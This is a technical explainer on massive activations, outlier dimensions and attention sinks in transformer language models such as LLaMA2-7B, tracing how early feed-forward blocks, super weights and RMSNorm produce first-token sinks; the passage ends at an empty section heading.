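# Massive activations and outlier dimensions in transformers, and their effects on interpretability methods

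## Background: the residual stream, normalization and three kinds of outlier

Massive activations are individual values inside a transformer that are at least about a thousand times larger than the typical value around them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, February 2024) introduced the term and reported at most four such values among roughly 40,000 in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found them in 20 of 24 recent open checkpoints.

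The same models also tend to have outlier dimensions and attention sinks. Outlier dimensions are coordinates of a model's internal vectors that hold unusually large values at a great many positions in the text. An attention sink is a single token, usually the first, that receives most of the attention from many of the model's attention heads (the components that move information between words), whatever the token means. These outliers matter to interpretability researchers because their tools rely on lengths, averages, angles and squared errors, and a few huge values can determine all of these.

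### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. In LLaMA2-7B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector. This running vector, one per token, is called the residual stream. Sun and colleagues use "activation" to mean a single number in the residual stream, at one token and one coordinate.

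In symbols, if $h_i$ is a token's vector before block $i$ and $F_i$ is the computation in that block, then

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)).$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (March 2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, unroll this into a plain sum, the starting vector plus the outputs of all blocks so far:

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(h_j)).$$

Whatever one block adds therefore stays in the vector until a later block adds something close to its negative.

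Each attention block in LLaMA2-7B contains 32 heads. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query $q_i$ of token $i$ with the keys $k_j$ of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights with the softmax function:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}.$$

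Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. The head's output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors under these weights. Because the weights must sum to one, a head has to assign its full weight even when no earlier token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation of sinks. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always one.

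The feed-forward block in the Llama family multiplies the vector by two matrices, passes one result through a smooth nonlinear function, multiplies the two results together coordinate by coordinate, and projects the product back to 4,096 coordinates. Massive activations originate mainly in this coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

Many models come with a BOS token, a special token that marks the beginning of a sequence. Researchers can put it in front of the text or leave it off, and the choice affects almost every measurement in this field. Sun and colleagues (February 2024) left it off in their main experiments, so their "first token" is an ordinary word. When they added it, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B kept their positions and coordinates, while in Mixtral-8x7B some moved onto the BOS token. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury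 and colleagues (2025) objected that models normally receive this token in real use. They ran every model with and without it and found that the choice matters a good deal for Google's Gemma models.

### Normalization, and what it leaves alone

Before a block works on a vector, the model rescales it. There are two common ways to do so. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

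$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i.$$

RMSNorm, which LLaMA2 uses, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{j} x_j^2}.$$

The gains $g_i$ and biases $b_i$ are learned. Before applying the gains, RMSNorm rescales a vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for LLaMA2-7B, without changing its direction.

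Where the model applies this step matters a great deal. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that most large language models use the pre-norm design, in which each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original, unnormalized vector. The older post-norm design normalizes after the addition, which brings the stored vector back to a standard size each time. Pre-norm doesn't rescale the stored vector, so nothing in the design limits how large it can grow. The normalized copy is limited, however. Sun and colleagues (March 2026) prove that no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ after RMSNorm, again leaving the gains aside.

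In LLaMA2-7B, the residual stream can differ greatly from the normalized vector that the next block receives. At the first token, in the middle layers, two coordinates have values of about 2,557 and −1,507, while a typical value in the model is about 0.2. Those two coordinates alone give the vector a length of roughly 2,970 and a root mean square of about 46. Dividing by 46 turns them into about 55 and −33, and turns a value of 0.2 into 0.004. At an ordinary token with a root mean square of, say, 0.5, the same 0.2 would become 0.4. The next block therefore receives moderate values at both tokens, but at the first token nearly all coordinates except those two are close to zero. A researcher who saves the residual stream for analysis gets the vector before normalization, which still contains the 2,557.

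### Three tools that work on these vectors

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. It computes $w \cdot x + b$ for an activation vector $x$ and predicts the class from the sign. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

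A steering vector is a vector $v$ that researchers add to the residual stream while the model runs to change its behaviour. They replace $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to compute $v$ is to take the mean activation over prompts that show some behaviour and subtract the mean over prompts that do not.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, which go by the name of features or latents. In its standard form an encoder computes how strongly each latent is active, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

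$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. The hope is that each remaining latent stands for something a person can recognise. Large values can dominate the squared error, which causes problems. Missing a value of 2,557 by one percent adds about 650 to the error, while missing a value of 0.2 entirely adds 0.04.

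### Massive activations

Sun and colleagues (February 2024) call their definition of massive activations "loose but broad". An activation is massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in its hidden state, which is the full table of activations at one layer, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate.

In LLaMA2-7B, the values that pass this test occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or newline in the text. A text without either mark has two massive activations instead of four. In one example, the four massive activations had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The next largest magnitude was 157, the tenth largest was 46, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, and their size stays nearly constant until layer 30. LLaMA2-13B has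 two massive activations, both at the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues (March 2026) call a token that carries massive activations a spike token.

Besides being unusually large, these values vary little with the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are under 6% of the mean's magnitude. By comparison, an activation at the edge of the top 1% averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so even its sign changed from text to text.

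The test's result can depend on which activations the median covers. Chen and colleagues compute it over the coordinates of the one token that carries the large value, not over all tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, fails by this measure because its peak is 7,968 and the median at that token is 13.9, a ratio of only about 574. The same table gives 1.37 as the threshold for the top 10% of activations. Since this is below 13.9, the threshold must cover other tokens too. If the median were taken over the whole hidden state, as in the original definition, the model would apparently pass easily. The other three models that failed did so because their activations are small overall, with none above 1,000 in the layers shown.

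### Outlier dimensions

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) described a different kind of large value, two years before massive activations were named. They wanted to run language models with 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers, but the method failed in larger models because certain coordinates were too large for the coarse 8-bit scale. They called these coordinates outlier features. A coordinate qualifies if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions.

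Dettmers and colleagues chose the 6.0 threshold because the loss of accuracy stopped once they kept every coordinate above that size in 16-bit precision. They set the two percentages so that the test would pick out exactly one coordinate in their smallest model, which had 125 million parameters. These practical choices don't imply that 6.0 is a natural boundary. The 6.0 is a magnitude, not a number of standard deviations, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a "6σ" rule.

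A massive activation is a single number, while an outlier feature is a whole coordinate across all tokens, so outlier features account for far more values. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates.

Sun and colleagues (February 2024) checked whether outlier features and massive activations occur in the same coordinates. They applied the Dettmers thresholds to the models they were studying, and also required each coordinate to pass on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were coordinates with massive activations.

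This result follows partly from the definitions. Six percent of a 4,096-token sequence is about 246 tokens, and coordinate 1415 is massive at only two. To count as an outlier feature, it would also have to exceed 6.0 at a couple of hundred ordinary tokens. The check shows that it does not, so its values are fairly small away from its two special tokens. In a ten-token sentence, however, two tokens make up 20%, so a coordinate could meet the token threshold on massive activations alone. Sun and colleagues also found the opposite case in an MAE vision transformer, which had no massive activations but had one coordinate, 927, that was uniformly large at every token.

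Outliers also look different before and after normalization. Dettmers and colleagues examined the inputs to the attention projections and the first feed-forward matrix, and in a pre-norm model most of these are normalized copies of the residual stream. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) shows the difference in LLaMA-7B. Before normalization, the model has massive activations in the thousands. After normalization, these are smaller but still prominent, and removing them reveals whole columns of moderately large values. Interpretability research generally uses the wider term "outlier dimension", or "rogue dimension", for any coordinate of the residual stream with unusually large values or variance at many tokens, whether or not it meets the exact thresholds of 2022.

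### Attention sinks

A sink is a matter of attention weights and has no coordinate of its own. Gu and colleagues measure it head by head. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, the sink score of token $k$ in a given head is the average attention that it receives from itself and all later tokens:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1} \sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}.$$

A head counts as having a sink at that token if the score exceeds 0.3, and the sink rate is the share of heads that have one. In LLaMA2-7B the rate for the first token is 92.47%. A head that spread its attention evenly over 64 tokens would give the first token a score of about 0.07, roughly a quarter of the threshold.

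Attention sinks depend little on the meaning of the text. When Gu and colleagues fed the model random tokens, the sink rate was still 90.13%. When they repeated a single token, the rate dropped to zero, because every copy carried massive activations and the attention spread across the copies.

Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to pick the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict but less sensitive to text length than higher values, and they recommend comparing models at one fixed length, such as 64 tokens. The exact threshold seems to matter fairly little, since *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports the same overall trends for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) also use 0.3, but they compute the rate separately for each layer and always divide by $T$. Their score is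 the same as Gu and colleagues' for the first token but lower for a token late in the text, because the average includes earlier tokens, which cannot attend to that token.

The survey by Su and colleagues gives a different test that is harder to compare with these. The test adds up all the attention a token receives and calls the token a sink if this total exceeds the average token's total by a large factor, for example 1,000. The attention each token gives sums to one, so the average total received is always one, and no token can receive more than $T$, the number of tokens. With a factor of 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore cannot contain a sink under this test, however uneven its attention.

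### Telling the three apart

| | Massive activation | Outlier dimension | Attention sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Very few; in LLaMA2-7B the first token and the first period or newline | Many; at least 6% in the 2022 test | One or a few, usually the first |
| Coordinates | A few fixed ones; 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B | The coordinate itself; 10 of them in LLaMA2-7B | None, since it concerns attention weights |
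| Constancy | Nearly the same value for every text | The coordinate recurs across texts; the test does not require a constant value | The position is mostly stable; the strength varies with the head and the text |

The literature does not apply these distinctions consistently. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "activation outliers" for massive activations, the large values at start tokens and tokens with little meaning. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues in practice define massive activations by the norm of the BOS token's whole vector, which can be large even when no single coordinate stands out. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) does distinguish massive activations from channel-wise outliers, where "channel" means a coordinate. When a paper reports removing "the outliers", it helps to check whether it changed a few values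 at one or two tokens or an entire coordinate at every token.

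## How massive activations arise and become attention sinks

In most pre-norm models, a massive activation appears in one or two steps. A feed-forward block near the start writes a huge value into the residual stream, later blocks hardly change it, and one or more blocks near the end mostly cancel it by adding roughly its negative. Every attention block in between reads a normalized copy of the vector containing this value. That copy is almost identical across texts, and many heads give it most of their attention. Researchers have traced this process most closely in LLaMA2-7B.

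### Written early and cancelled late

To find where the values come from, Sun and colleagues (March 2026) recorded the three largest magnitudes after every block, both in the residual stream and in the block's own output. They number the blocks in a single sequence, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for feed-forward, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of the second layer.

In LLaMA2-7B, the spike tokens have ordinary magnitudes until block 4, which Sun and colleagues call a step-up block. This block outputs extreme values in a few coordinates, which become massive activations when added to the residual stream. Near the end of the model, a step-down block outputs values of about the same size and opposite sign in the same coordinates, so the sum returns to a normal range.

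| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |

The blocks between step-up and cancellation also write to these coordinates, but their contributions are typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the massive activation, or about 2.5 to 25 per block for a value of 2,557. The plateau therefore persists without these blocks having to maintain it. All the step-up blocks in the table are feed-forward blocks, but not all the cancelling blocks are, since block 55 in Qwen2.5-7B is an attention block.

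Some models don't follow this pattern. Owen and colleagues plotted the largest magnitudes at each layer and found the sudden rise, plateau and fall in LLaMA2-7B, but the values climb in several steps through the intermediate layers in Falcon-2-11B and spike at the last layer in Gemma-7B.

### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

A feed-forward block receives a normalized vector $\tilde h$ whose length is $\sqrt{d}$. How can it return a value in the thousands for one token and almost nothing for the next? The answer lies in the multiplication at its centre. Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the $i$-th rows of its two input matrices, the gate and up projections, and $D_{k,i}$ for an entry of the output matrix, the down projection. Each index $i$ is one neuron of the block. Output coordinate $k$ is then

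$$y_k = \sum_i D_{k,i}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot \tilde h)\,(u_i \cdot \tilde h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU, the smooth nonlinear function in Llama models, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero. It turns 10 into 9.9995 and −10 into −0.0005. Sun and colleagues (March 2026) compared the gate vector before and after SiLU on 1,024 sentences. For spike tokens in the step-up and step-down blocks, both its direction and its length stayed about the same. They could therefore replace $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$ for these tokens, which makes the output a quadratic form:

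$$y_k \approx \tilde h^\top U_k \tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{k,i}\, g_i u_i^\top.$$

Only the symmetric part of the matrix, $S_k = \tfrac12 (U_k + U_k^\top)$, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so the output is a sum of squared projections onto them, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. In the coordinates that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is far larger than all the others. With $s$ as its eigenvector of length one and $\theta$ as the angle between $s$ and $\tilde h$,

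$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta.$$

The last step holds because $\tilde h$ has length $\sqrt d$. Sun and colleagues give the result as $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which omits the square.

The block can produce a massive activation without enormous weights if its input points in the right direction. With $d = 4{,}096$, a $\lambda$ of only 0.62 is enough for an input perfectly aligned with $s$ to produce 2,557. With the same $\lambda$, an input at 60 degrees to $s$ produces 639, and one in a random direction produces 0.62 on average, because $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$. The approximation gives the same output for $\tilde h$ and $-\tilde h$, but the real SiLU suppresses the output for $-\tilde h$.

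A single direction dominates because of how the weights are structured. In the affected coordinates, Sun and colleagues found that certain neurons had unusually large entries $D_{k,i}$ and nearly parallel rows $g_i$ and $u_i$. Each neuron contributes the matrix $\tfrac12 D_{k,i}(g_i u_i^\top + u_i g_i^\top)$ to $S_k$. This matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, $\tfrac12 D_{k,i}(g_i \cdot u_i \pm \lVert g_i\rVert \lVert u_i\rVert)$. When the two rows are exactly parallel, one eigenvalue is zero, the other is $D_{k,i}\lVert g_i\rVert\lVert u_i\rVert$, and $s$ is the direction the rows share.

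To see how common such coordinates are, Sun and colleagues calculated the size of $U_k$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) for every output coordinate of every feed-forward block. It was exceptionally large only in the step-up and step-down blocks, and only in the coordinates that carry massive activations, which in Llama-3-8B are 788, 1384 and 4062.

The affected coordinates of a model also have almost the same $s$. An input that triggers one of them therefore triggers them all, and the ratios between their values depend on the eigenvalues, which are fixed by the weights. This fits well with measurements by Sun and colleagues (February 2024). In LLaMA2-7B, they found that the standard deviation of each of the two largest values is 5.5% of its mean, as one would expect if both values scale with the same factor $(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$.

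This derivation applies to feed-forward blocks that multiply two projections. GPT-2's feed-forward blocks don't do this, but GPT-2 also has massive activations, so the multiplication can't be the only way they arise. Training runs with other block designs, covered in a later section, support the same conclusion.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight can do great damage to a model, as we would expect if one neuron and one output entry produce most of a massive activation. They call such a weight a super weight, and it always lies in the down projection of a feed-forward block, usually an early one.

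Their search needs only one prompt. They record the largest input and output of every down projection and look for the layer where both spike. The position of the input spike gives the neuron, and that of the output spike gives the residual stream coordinate. They then set the weight connecting the two to zero and repeat the search until the large values are mostly gone. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights, and the most they found was six, in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Fine-tuning to follow instructions did not change the positions of these weights in the models they checked.

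In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates that carry massive activations. It is in the second layer, which contains step-up block 4. The super weight of LLaMA2-13B is in the fourth layer and writes to coordinate 4743. Massive activations also appear in that layer, and coordinate 4743 is one of those that carry them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, identified neuron 7890 differently, by searching for neurons with exceptionally long rows in the gate and up projections. They found that the first token aligns with this neuron's gate row and produces a huge activation, while later tokens align poorly or produce almost none. Most of the neuron's output weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for coordinate 2533.

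Yu and colleagues set the one super weight in the original Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on Wikipedia text. When they instead deleted 7,000 of the largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, accuracy fell only to 69.22%.

Removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%, so other weights must supply the remaining quarter. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the massive activation, accuracy rose to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of the lost accuracy. Some of the remaining loss may occur because a super weight affects its coordinate at every token, not just at the spike token. Deleting the weight therefore overstates how much the model depends on the massive activation alone.

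### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

Almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first. Sun and colleagues (March 2026) tested this by putting every item of each model's vocabulary at the first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 items became spike tokens, meaning tokens with massive activations, as did 98.4% of items in Qwen2.5-7B and 99.9% in Qwen3-8B. The same items rarely became spike tokens later in the text. The few exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose starting vectors had barely changed from their random initial values.

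Because the first token's attention weight on itself is always one, the softmax has no effect there, and the attention block reduces to a fixed matrix:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h) = \sum_{m} W_O^{(m)\top} W_V^{(m)\top}\, \tilde h = W_{VO}^\top\, \tilde h.$$

Here $W_V^{(m)}$ and $W_O^{(m)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $m$. Sun and colleagues argue that this map, which is the same for every prompt, steers first tokens towards the trigger direction $s$. But later tokens pass through the same matrices, so the map alone can't distinguish the first token from the rest. The difference must come from the averaging, which doesn't apply to the first token.

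Li and colleagues tested whether attention sinks depend on absolute position in LLaMA2-7B. They changed the attention mask so that the token at position 10 could no longer attend to any earlier token, and left the mask unchanged for all later tokens. Position 10 became a new attention sink, so sinks do not depend on absolute position, at least in this model.

They also asked which consequence of averaging is responsible. An average of several value vectors varies less from text to text than a single value vector does, just as the average of several dice rolls varies less than one roll. On sequences of random tokens, the outputs at the first position varied far more than those at later positions. To imitate this at position 10, they took the mean $\mu$ of the value vectors over many random texts and stretched the token's deviation from it:

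$$o' = \mu + a\,(o - \mu).$$

As $a$ increased, the token drew more attention until it became the dominant sink. Multiplying the whole output $o$ by the same factor had no such effect. The effect seems to depend on the part of the vector that distinguishes one token from another, since a longer vector alone is not enough.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, give a simple model of the averaging. They assume that all value vectors have length one and share a component $\alpha$ along a common direction, and are otherwise random. If a token attends to earlier tokens with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

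$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The sum is 1 for the first token and 1/64 for equal weights over 64 tokens. The measured lengths in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B fall as the model predicts, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.82 at the second, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth.

This model accounts for the greater length, but it doesn't explain how different first tokens come to share a direction. Averaging removes the random parts and keeps the common one, so in the model later tokens lie closer to the common direction than the first token does. The first two positions also differ in length by only about 6%, which seems too small to explain why one has a massive activation and the other has none. Something has to turn a larger spread into a consistent signal. A feed-forward block could do this in principle, because products of projections can respond to the size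 of a deviation whatever its sign. Peng and colleagues find signs of separation at this stage. Once they subtract the output of one attention head, the first tokens form a cluster in the up projection of the first feed-forward block, before the large amplification in the second.

Averaging also explains the effect of repeated tokens that Gu and colleagues reported. The average of identical value vectors is that same vector, so every copy of a repeated token gets the same attention output as a first token and can develop massive activations.

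### The BOS token and the delimiters

Since nearly any first token works, a model shouldn't need the BOS token to form a sink. When Peng and colleagues removed it, the sink rate at the first position in Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 93.69% to 89.40%. Nearly all of this drop comes from the first two layers, whose rates we can calculate from the rates they report without the first layer and without the first two. With the BOS token, about 37% of heads in the first layer and 99% in the second have a sink at the first position. Without it, practically none do in either layer. From the third layer on, the rate is about 95% with or without the BOS token.

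The BOS token appears to become a sink at an earlier layer because its starting vector is always the same, so the model can identify it without comparing positions. An ordinary first token needs two layers of computation before the heads treat it as a sink. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) describes a similar delay in three models with about a billion parameters, including Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. At all ten points in training that it sampled, its test classed no heads in the first two layers as first-token heads. The Llama-3.1-8B figures show that this pattern doesn't hold for every model whose input starts with a BOS token.

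In Mistral-7B, by contrast, removing the BOS token lowers the rate at the first position from 87.45% to 1.87%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a limited stretch of recent text, so the BOS token is often outside this window during training. That is plausible, but the Llama and Mistral models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the window's effect. The rate also covers only the first position, and some sinks may have been elsewhere, since Sun and colleagues (February 2024) found massive activations in Mistral-7B at delimiters and at words with little meaning.

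Delimiters such as periods and newlines can reach the same state in the middle of a text. According to Sun and colleagues (March 2026), their starting vectors are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's vector of learned gains. RMSNorm therefore multiplies large coordinates by large gains, which makes the normalized vector unusually long. As a result, the delimiter attends mainly to itself in many early-layer heads, whatever came before it. It then undergoes almost the same fixed linear map as a first token and ends up aligned with $s$.

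This explains why a period can become a spike token. It doesn't obviously explain why only the first period or newline does so in LLaMA2-7B, since the second period has the same starting vector. It also doesn't predict which models will have spikes at delimiters, and LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2 have spikes only at the first token.

### One layer or several

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one layer per model, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B, their main example, it is layer 7. The massive activation always appeared in that layer across different kinds of prompts, ranging from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

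Their account gives a larger role to the normalization just before the feed-forward block. In layer 7, RMSNorm produces a much longer vector for the first token than for the others. All normalized vectors have the same length before the gains are applied, so the first token's vector must end up longer because more of its length lies in coordinates with large gains. This difference matters because the amplifier is quadratic, so doubling an input's length without changing its direction quadruples the output. Sun and colleagues (March 2026) fold the gains into the weight matrices, so the two accounts agree more than their wording suggests.

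Shi and colleagues then removed each component in turn. Without the normalization step, the massive activation persisted but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block is the main source and that normalization sets the scale. However, the appearance of large values without the feed-forward block suggests that it is not the only source.

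The layers reported for the Qwen models match the step-up blocks. Layer 7 of Qwen3-8B contains block 14, and layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B contains block 8. But Qwen2.5-7B has a second step-up block in the next layer, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B and Pythia 410M also build up their massive activations in more than one stage. The evidence therefore fits "one or two early blocks" better than "a single layer".

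Findings for the Llama 3 family are harder to reconcile. Shi and colleagues put the layer at 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and at 7 in its instruction-tuned version. Peng and colleagues see the first token's vector become very long within two layers in Llama-3.1-8B, even without the BOS token. Since Yu and colleagues found that instruction tuning leaves super weights in place, the shift from 6 to 7 may come from how Shi and colleagues choose the layer rather than from a difference between the models.

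Shi and colleagues also saw large values in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B but did not explain them. Step-down blocks are a plausible explanation, since a block that cancels a massive activation must produce a very large output. In the closely related Qwen3-8B, step-down blocks 70 and 72 are the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers.

### What RMSNorm does to a spike token

To compare a spike token with an ordinary one after normalization, take a vector with $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates, two of which hold 2,557 and −1,507 while the other 4,094 hold 0.3. Its root mean square is

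$$\sqrt{\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2 + 4094 \times 0.3^2}{4096}} \approx 46.4.$$

Ignoring the gains, RMSNorm divides every coordinate by this number. If every coordinate of an ordinary token is 0.3, the root mean square is also 0.3, and dividing by it makes each coordinate 1.

| | First spike coordinate | Second spike coordinate | Every other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike token, before | 2,557 | −1,507 | 0.3 |
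| Spike token, after | 55.1 | −32.5 | 0.0065 |
| Ordinary token, before | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary token, after | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sun and colleagues (March 2026) conclude that this operation keeps the values within $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 here. Making a massive activation ten times larger has little effect, since 55 is already close to the limit.

The vector is also sparse. Its squared length is always 4,096, and the two spike coordinates account for all but about 0.17 of this. Any information about the token in the other 4,094 coordinates remains, but at about 1/150 of its strength in the ordinary token.

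Finally, the normalized vector is nearly the same for all spike tokens. If two spike tokens had the same two large values, their normalized vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999 even if all their other coordinates had opposite signs. The large values can also differ between tokens, as long as their ratio is the same. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, suppose that the magnitudes 2,622 and 1,547 belong to the first token, and 802 and 477 to the delimiter. RMSNorm would turn them into about 55.1 and 32.5 at the first token and 55.0 and 32.7 at the delimiter, which almost completely removes the threefold difference in size. Sun and colleagues (March 2026) confirmed this pattern in LLaMA2-7B, where the vectors of different spike tokens vary before the step-up block but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

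The constancy holds across layers as well. Peng and colleagues show that a small addition $\delta$ changes the normalized vector by about

$$\frac{\delta_\perp}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)},$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ at right angles to $h$. They derive this for weight updates during training, to argue that a long vector keeps a stable direction while the model learns. It applies equally to anything a later block adds to the residual stream. With a root mean square of 46.4, a given addition turns the first token's vector about 155 times less than it would turn the ordinary token's in the table. Attention blocks throughout the middle of the model thus receive nearly the same input at this position.

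The learned gains make the vector less concentrated than in the worked example. In Llama-3.1-8B, Peng and colleagues found that between 16 and 32 coordinates of the BOS token differ clearly from those of other tokens, more than the handful that count as massive. The gains shrink the largest values to about the range of other coordinates. The remaining coordinates stay closer to zero than they are at other positions, so the vector is still unusually concentrated.

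### From a constant key to an attention sink

For the spike token in the example, nearly all the coordinates are too small to matter when a head multiplies the normalized vector by its key matrix. The key is therefore approximately

$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx 55.1\, r_1 - 32.5\, r_2,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rows of the key matrix that belong to the two spike coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B a key has 128 coordinates, but the keys of spike tokens lie in the small space that these rows span. Sun and colleagues (March 2026) found that it usually has only one or two dimensions. Within a head, the key is also almost the same for every prompt, so it behaves much like a learned constant.

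The attention a token receives depends on how its score compares with the scores of the other tokens. For a query $q$, the spike token's lead over token $j$, before the softmax, is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{q \cdot (k_{\text{sink}} - k_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens generally align better with the spike token's constant key than with the keys of other ordinary tokens. The spike token then gets a higher attention score than the other tokens on almost any text, which makes it a sink. In other heads, the queries align better with ordinary keys, so attention follows the content of the text and the same spike token can receive little of it.

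The lead doesn't have to be large. If a query can attend to 64 tokens and the other 63 all have the same score, a lead of 3.3 gives the sink 30% of the attention, the usual threshold for counting a token as a sink. A lead of 5 gives it 70%. Among 4,096 tokens, that lead gives only 3.5%, and reaching 30% takes a lead of about 7.5. The sink's share depends on the number of tokens, which is one reason to compare sink rates at a fixed text length.

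Sun and colleagues (February 2024) observed such a lead in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Phi-2. After massive activations appeared, the scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while the scores for spike tokens were slightly positive. The evidence for the geometry behind this lead is weaker. Sun and colleagues (March 2026) illustrate it with a two-dimensional t-SNE map of queries and keys for one sink head and one ordinary head, but t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. Their derivation also leaves out rotary position embeddings, which Llama models use to rotate queries and keys according to their positions. In practice, the lead can therefore change with the distance between two tokens, even when the key before rotation is constant.

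The timing fits the account fairly well. In LLaMA2-7B, attention to the first token jumps in the layer that first receives the massive activation as input. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found strong sinks in layer 8, right after the massive activation emerges in layer 7. They also found a sink in layer 7 itself, where attention runs before the feed-forward block writes the massive activation, so that sink can't depend on it. They suggest that the first token's vector already had a fairly fixed direction. The first-layer sinks in Llama-3.1-8B with a BOS token are a similar case.

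### Removing the spike

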